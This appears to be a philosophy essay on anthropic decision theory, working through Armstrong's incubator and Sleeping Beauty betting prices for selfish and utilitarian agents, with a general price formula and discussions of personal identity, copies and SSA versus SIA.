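We also cannot infer either a bettor's probabilities or her decision theory from her choices alone. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who follows SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who follows SIA.

Let p be a buyer's credence in tails, and let k be the number of winning tickets she credits to her own choice if the coin landed tails. Her break-even price x satisfies

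x/(1 − x) = k · p/(1 − p).

Her price therefore lets us infer only the product of k and her odds on tails. We cannot infer how much she cares about the other person from k alone, because k also depends on how much of a joint result she credits to herself.

| Price | Credence in tails | Whose winnings count | Share of the joint result she credits to herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Her own | Not applicable |
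| 1/2 | 1/2 | Both people's | Half |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | Her own | Not applicable |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | Both people's | Half |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | Both people's | All |
| 4/5 | 2/3 | Both people's | All |

The price a buyer pays does not show whether she is selfish, because both disputed prices, 1/2 and 2/3, are consistent with either selfishness or concern for her double.

A person may give chocolate to her double for selfish reasons, even when both know how the coin landed. Suppose the machine has created two people, and we tell both that the coin landed tails. We offer each a choice between one chocolate for herself and three for the person in the other room. The coin no longer matters, but the two choices are still linked. If both give, each receives three chocolates, and if both keep, each has one. A selfish evidential decision theorist will therefore give, because her giving is a sign that she will receive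 three. A selfish causal decision theorist will keep the one.

We could break the link by making the offer to only one of them and telling her so. If she then gives up her chocolate, she probably cares about the other person. But she can distinguish herself from her double, because only she received an offer. Like Armstrong's buyer who hears her room number, she may no longer value the other person as she did when she could have been either of them.

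## Which added assumptions yield a selfish utility function

A selfish woman in the incubator can't name a price until she knows whose money counts as hers. Armstrong first thought that selfishness had a single correct price of 1/2. In October 2014 he accepted lackofcheese's argument for 2/3, but an argument for 1/2 still seemed just as good to him. He concluded that each price is right for a different kind of selfish person. Our ordinary idea of selfishness comes from people who live one continuous life without being copied, and there is more than one way to extend it to people whom a machine may have copied.

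### Beauty and Snow White

The machine can create two people, whom Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty and Snow White in the 2017 version of his paper. They are exactly alike, and neither knows which she is. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates both. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates only one, who is equally likely to be either.

A *physically selfish* Beauty values only Beauty, so if the machine makes Snow White instead, Beauty does not care about Snow White's money. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty values whoever exists on heads, since that person has exactly her mind. On tails, when both women exist, she cares only about her own money. The table gives Beauty's utility if everyone buys the ticket at price x, with the two utilitarians for comparison.

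| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish | Average utilitarian | Total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty alone | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White alone | 1/4 | 0 | −x | −x | −x |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 2(1 − x) |

The expected utilities of the two selfish agents, and the prices at which they break even, are:

- Physically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x, so x = 2/3
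- Psychologically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so x = 1/2

The calculations for Snow White are the same with the names exchanged. At a price of 60 cents, a physically selfish woman expects to gain 5 cents and a psychologically selfish one expects to lose 10. Their calculations differ only for the world in which the other woman is alone.

Armstrong can also derive the utilitarians' prices from what Beauty would plan on Sunday, so his case does not depend on these calculations. He uses two further principles to extend the derivation to selfish people in the incubator problem.

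Under the principle of *irrelevant outside details*, people should make the same decision in two problems if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same, however the problems came about. Armstrong supports it by imagining that Beauty takes a second drug, which erases her memories from before Monday but leaves her preferences and general knowledge intact. When she wakes, someone offers to restore the lost memories for a fee, just long enough for her to decide about the ticket. He thinks she should refuse, because nothing she could remember would affect the decision. If so, it should not matter whether Sunday happened, and the utilitarians in the incubator problem can use Beauty's prices. Someone who agrees with DiGiovanni might still pay for the memories, to find out whether she had committed herself to a choice on Sunday.

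The principle of *irrelevant inside details* is the later form of Armstrong's isomorphic decisions axiom. The psychologically selfish agent has the same utility as the average utilitarian in every row of the table, so under this principle she should also pay 1/2.

Because the physically selfish agent's utilities do not match either utilitarian's row by row, Armstrong relies instead on the fact that her expected utility is half the total utilitarian's. This requires her to average the two heads worlds first, and she does not exist in one of them. In a footnote, Armstrong doubts that a veil of ignorance can extend to not knowing whether one exists. This is a weakness in the derivation, but it need not change the price, since she also pays 2/3 if she rules out the world where she does not exist.

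### A formula for every price

Armstrong calculates each price separately. The formula below, which is not from his paper, covers all of them and makes it easier to see where they differ.

Suppose that Beauty values a dollar of her own at 1. Let w be the value she places on a dollar of Snow White's when Snow White exists alone, and let c be the value she places on it when they both exist. If everyone buys at price x, her expected utility is

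¼(−x) + ¼(−wx) + ½(1 + c)(1 − x).

This is zero when 2(1 + c)(1 − x) = (1 + w)x, so her break-even price is

x = 2(1 + c)/(3 + 2c + w).

| w | c | Who has these values | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Physically selfish agent | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | Psychologically selfish agent, average utilitarian | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | Total utilitarian | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | Indexical total utilitarian | 4/5 |
| 1 | −1 | Armstrong's rival, who hates a double that exists beside her | 0 |
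| −1 | −1 | A rival who hates the other person in every world | Any |

In the last row, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The rival's expected utility is zero at every price, so she is indifferent between everyone buying and everyone refusing.

The physically selfish agent and the total utilitarian pay the same price because each cares about Snow White the same amount in every world. The formula gives 2/3 whenever w and c are equal, unless both are −1. For example, Beauty would also pay 2/3 if she valued each of Snow White's dollars at 30 cents. The price drops below 2/3 only if w is greater than c, which means that Beauty cares more about Snow White when Snow White has taken her place than when they are both alive. It would be odd to feel this way about a stranger, and it makes sense for a selfish person only if she regards the Snow White who exists alone as herself.

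Mixed preferences fall in between. A woman who is half physically and half psychologically selfish has a w of 1/2 and a c of 0, and pays 4/7, or about 57 cents. Replacing the physically selfish half with a total utilitarian one makes w 1 and c 1/2, and raises the price to 60 cents. A total utilitarian on her own would pay the same as a physically selfish agent, but Armstrong notes that her utilities are twice as large, so they count for more in a mixture.

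Consistency determines neither w nor c. For any pair of values, we can write Beauty's utility function with names instead of "I", as Beauty's money, plus w times Snow White's money when Snow White is alone, plus c times Snow White's money when both exist. This function is world-determined, so an updateless agent can keep it without ever wanting to change how she decides.

Beauty would be inconsistent if she changed w from 1 to 0 on learning her name, just as Jack was when he stopped averaging on learning his. But consistency does not determine which value she should start with.

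### Who would have been me

To choose w, a selfish Beauty must decide whether the woman who exists alone on heads is herself in any sense that matters to her. Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness come from two theories of personal identity. The Stanford lecture *Can you be selfish without a self?* defines the physical criterion as the view that a future person is me if she has my brain and body, and these are physically continuous in the meantime. Under psychological theories, identity depends instead on connections such as memory.

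Both theories are about one person at different times. No body or memory continues from a woman on tails to a woman on heads, because they belong to different possible worlds and neither existed before the toss. Snow White on heads is exactly like Beauty, but she does not remember being Beauty and her body was never Beauty's. A theory of survival therefore gives w a value only if we add a claim about who a person could have been.

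One might say that a person could not have come from different matter. Suppose the machine has two bins of atoms, and always makes Beauty from one and Snow White from the other. If Beauty could only have come from her own bin, then Snow White on heads is a different person, and w is 0 for a selfish Beauty. This gives the physical view a clear meaning, and it matches how we think about siblings. If a woman's parents had had a different child instead of her, we would not say that she had been born with another face.

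But the answer depends on how the machine works. Suppose that on heads it takes half of the atoms from each bin. If Beauty counts the resulting woman as fully herself, she will pay up to $1/2. If she counts her as half herself, her expected utility is ½(−x/2) + ½(1 − x), and she will pay up to $2/3. If she does not count her at all, she has nothing to lose on heads and will pay up to $1. It is hard to believe that the origin of atoms she cannot tell apart should change her price by up to 50 cents.

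The case for setting w at 1 is that we do not value people for their atoms. If you learned that the machine had made your oldest friend from the other bin, you would have no reason to like her less. A selfish person could take the same attitude to herself and care about whoever has her mind.

Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory offers a model for why Beauty stops caring about Snow White on tails, even though Snow White's mind is just as much like hers. On this theory, a later person is you if she continues you more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. Whether someone is you can therefore depend on who else exists. If we apply this across possible worlds, Snow White is the closest person to Beauty when only Snow White exists, but Beauty is closer to herself when both exist. This gives w = 1 and c = 0.

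The idea does not resolve ties. Suppose the machine can also make a third woman, Rose Red, and that on one toss it makes Snow White and Rose Red but not Beauty. They are equally close to Beauty. She could care about neither of them, add up their winnings or average them, and her reason for caring about a lone double gives her no basis for choosing among these options.

A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* thought a selfish agent should care about a particular individual. Both of Armstrong's selfish agents do, and they disagree only about which people in other worlds count as that individual.

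### How to combine several candidates

A similar question arises on tails for a woman who has not heard her name, since she might be either of the two people there. In Armstrong's version the answer does not affect the price, because Beauty and Snow White would recommend the same one. They disagree if the machine always makes Beauty on heads and adds Snow White on tails. A physically selfish Beauty would then want to pay up to $0.50, while Snow White would want to pay up to $1, because she exists only on tails, where every ticket wins.

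Since neither woman knows which she is, they have to follow the same policy. Suppose that each gives weight v to Beauty's interests and 1 − v to Snow White's. Her expected utility is

v[½(−x) + ½(1 − x)] + (1 − v)[½(1 − x)],

and she breaks even when x = 1/(1 + v). With equal weights, she pays 2/3. The best reason for equal weights is that she has no evidence about which woman she is. But if she averages over whoever exists, she gives Beauty a weight of one half on tails and a full weight on heads, and she pays 1/2. Her reason may be that she is certain to be somebody, so her concern for herself should always add up to one whole person.

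It is also debatable whether two identical people have twice as much to gain as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Dai imagined Omega announcing that we all live in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running on separate computers. The owners are nearly out of money. They can keep one copy running for certain, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so someone who adds up the value of every copy should be indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one for certain, because further copies of himself seemed to add little. He did not know whether an egoist with twice as many copies has twice as much pleasure.

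One reader explained Dai's preference as ordinary caution. Another replied that people are cautious with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone would still have to explain why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth. A third reader found indifference more reasonable when he supposed that someone richer was already paying to keep another 50 copies running, as we would expect if people mainly want at least one copy to survive.

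Readers also connected the question with a paper by Nick Bostrom on whether two brains in the same state have two experiences or one. Bostrom found it implausible that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. If he is right, the two women on tails enjoy two wins.

If the two identical women share only one experience, adding their wins together is a mistake. Someone who values only experiences would then count one loss on heads and one gain on tails, and pay 1/2, even if she cared about everybody. But this argument works only while the women remain identical. If they leave their rooms and spend their money differently, they will have different experiences to add up.

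### Weighting people by simplicity

Equal weights are impossible if there are infinitely many people you might be, because equal positive weights cannot then add up to one. UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") avoids this by giving more weight to people who are easier to describe. The universal distribution weights data by the length of the computer programs that can produce it, and each extra bit halves a program's contribution. To apply it to a person, we usually imagine a program that first describes a world and then locates her experience within it.

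If the machine always makes Beauty on heads, and locating Snow White takes one more bit than locating Beauty, then Beauty has twice Snow White's weight. This makes v 2/3 and the price 60 cents. In Armstrong's version, where heads is equally likely to produce either woman, these weights make no difference because both women recommend a price of 2/3 of a dollar.

The result also depends on how the program finds a person. The calculation above assumes that locating Beauty takes the same number of bits whether or not Snow White exists. A program might instead pick at random from the people in the world. It would always find the one person on heads, and would find each of the two people on tails half the time. Someone using those weights would pay 1/2 in either version. So we can't tell whether UDASSA gives 1/2 or 2/3 without knowing which programs are shortest, and nobody has a practical way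 of finding out.

Dai invented UDASSA but moved away from it before he developed updateless decision theory, as he explains in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) objected that there are infinitely many universal computers, each of which gives a different universal distribution. We would need a reason to choose one, and he could not imagine what such a reason would look like. He also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics.

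If the weights describe how much a person cares and need no objective basis, they are just additional preferences. They are also strange preferences for an egoist, because a toothache will hurt her as much in a room with a long number on the door as in Room 1.

Armstrong says his approach has no intrinsic problem with infinitely many observers, for example if utilities are bounded, so infinity alone does not require a selfish person to adopt simplicity weights.

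### What a world without me is worth

A physically selfish Beauty does not care what Snow White does with her money in a world where Beauty does not exist, but she may still care that she does not exist. Let C be the value she places on that world. In the incubator, C does not affect her price.

C matters when a person's choice affects whether she exists. Suppose that a machine can predict what Beauty would do. If its coin lands tails, it makes her and asks for $100. If the coin lands heads, it makes her only if she would have paid on tails, and asks for nothing. It never makes anybody else. If her life is worth L dollars to her, the two policies have these expected values:

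- Paying: ½(L − 100) + ½L = L − 50
- Refusing: ½L + ½C

Paying is the better policy if L − C is more than $100. If C is zero and her life is worth $1,000 to her, she should pay. If she considers a world without her just as good for her as one with her, C equals L and she should refuse.

The best argument for making C equal to L is that never existing harms nobody, because there is nobody to harm. Yet many people are glad to have been born, which suggests that they value their lives more than never having existed. One could also argue that a life and its absence cannot be compared from a selfish point of view. C would then be undefined, and neither policy would have an expected value.

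A woman who updates on her own existence can ignore all this, because she already exists when the machine asks for $100. She will refuse for the same reason she would refuse Omega in the counterfactual mugging, even if she would have wanted to be someone who pays.

### Which probabilities to use

Even if a woman has settled on physical selfishness, with w and c both zero, the price she pays depends on whether she follows SSA (1/2) or SIA (2/3).

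Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary chances because everyone accepts them. Neither long-run frequencies nor betting arguments decide between SSA and SIA, and he considers this failure one of the strongest signs that anthropic probability is the wrong tool. A defender of anthropic probabilities can answer that Beauty will soon open the door and see how the coin landed, so it is reasonable to ask what she expects to see, even if no bet can settle the question.

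The probabilities also depend on an assumption beyond the coin being fair. Armstrong's table has three worlds, two of them for heads, with a probability of 1/4 each. Dividing heads this way assumes that the machine could have made either of two different women. If w is 1, the division doesn't affect the price, because the psychologically selfish agent has the same utility in both heads worlds. If w is 0, the price depends on the division, so someone who says that heads can turn out in only one way will not accept 2/3 merely because the coin is fair.

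### Whether linked choices count

The formula also assumes that Beauty considers what everyone will do if she buys. A causal decision theorist would object that her purchase does not cause Snow White's. Without the effects of linked choices, c disappears, because Snow White will win or lose the same amount on tails whatever Beauty does. The w term also disappears if the choice that Snow White makes alone on heads is not Beauty's. Only Beauty's own ticket then remains, and her price is 2/3 however much she cares about Snow White. If Beauty regards that choice as her own, she counts Snow White's loss on heads and pays 1/2.

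Armstrong expects this objection and replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people, including their own future copies, to take linked decisions into account. Since he needs the principle of irrelevant inside details only for selfish agents, he suggests thinking of it as a deal that would benefit all of them if everyone followed it. But a selfish person can want everyone else to keep a deal and still prefer to break it herself. If the people are identical, she can't break it alone, because either all of them break it or none do. This is a good reply to someone who already takes linked decisions into account, but a causal decision theorist will say that her own choice still has no effect on the others.

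Armstrong extends the idea to people who are not identical. He calls a link between two people's decisions *self-confirming* if it becomes true when they both believe in it. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma who both believe that they will choose alike will do so. If they both believe that they will choose differently, they will reason the same way and still choose alike, which makes their belief false. The link "we decide independently" can also be self-confirming, and Armstrong describes causal decision theorists as people who have accepted such a link.

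In his example, two agents want money for the same cause, and each has an even chance of valuing a ticket at five pence more than it pays, perhaps because she likes the colour. At prices below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus five pence, they can safely believe that they will choose alike. Between those prices, an agent who likes the colour might buy if she were sure the other would do the same, but an agent who does not like it would refuse. The belief that they will choose alike could then be false, so they cannot rely on it, and neither buys.

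Selfish people could adopt the same rule, but it would not determine how they share the gains. Armstrong notes that people who differ may want different shares, which turns the decision into a negotiation. He leaves out a rule for dividing the gains because identical buyers do not need one.

### Does identity follow from what we care about?

These assumptions would be easier to choose if we knew who Beauty was and could work out from that what she should want. Armstrong thinks we should reason in the opposite direction, starting with a person's preferences and inferring a useful concept of identity from them. That concept may differ from one person to another. He defines physical and psychological selfishness by their utilities to avoid the disputes about identity that suggested these two kinds of selfishness.

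This approach has an advantage in cases where identity seems to lead to contradictions. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, imagined a general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten being a boy, although the officer remembered being the boy. If memory makes someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Talking only about concern avoids the contradiction, because the boy may care about the officer and the officer about the general even if the boy does not care about the general.

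Armstrong adds an evolutionary reason to distrust our intuitions about identity. A sense of identity helps us plan and keeps us from jumping out of a window in the belief that someone else will hit the ground. Our ancestors never faced duplication or amnesia drugs, so we should not expect that sense to be reliable in such cases. This argument weakens the intuitions behind w = 0 as much as those behind w = 1.

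But preferences alone do not show who a person is. A mother may care more about her daughter's future than about her own without being the same person as her daughter. To infer identity from preferences, we would first have to separate a person's concern for herself from her concern for other people, which already requires some idea of who she is. Her bets would not help us much either, because a price of 1/2 fits both a woman with w = 1 and c = 0 and a woman with w = 0 and c = −1/2, who does not care about Snow White when Snow White is alone and mildly dislikes her when they both exist.

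People also seem able to discover that they should have been concerned. When the Beauty who had forgotten her name learns that tomorrow's operation is hers, she becomes afraid. Her fear seems to respond to a fact that was already true, and it would be odd to say that the operation becomes hers because she fears it, so Armstrong's approach fits this case badly. The difficulty is less serious in the incubator, because even after we tell Beauty everything about the atoms, the rooms and the minds of both women, there may be no further fact about whether she would have been the woman on heads.

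When two definitions agree in ordinary cases, one may still be better in new cases. People who disagreed about whether whales were fish agreed that herring were, and closer study of whales settled the disagreement. Anyone who thinks w has a correct value must say what kind of study could settle it. Without such an account, a selfish woman may reasonably choose w by asking what she cares about, but she cannot use the price to prove that she has understood selfishness correctly.
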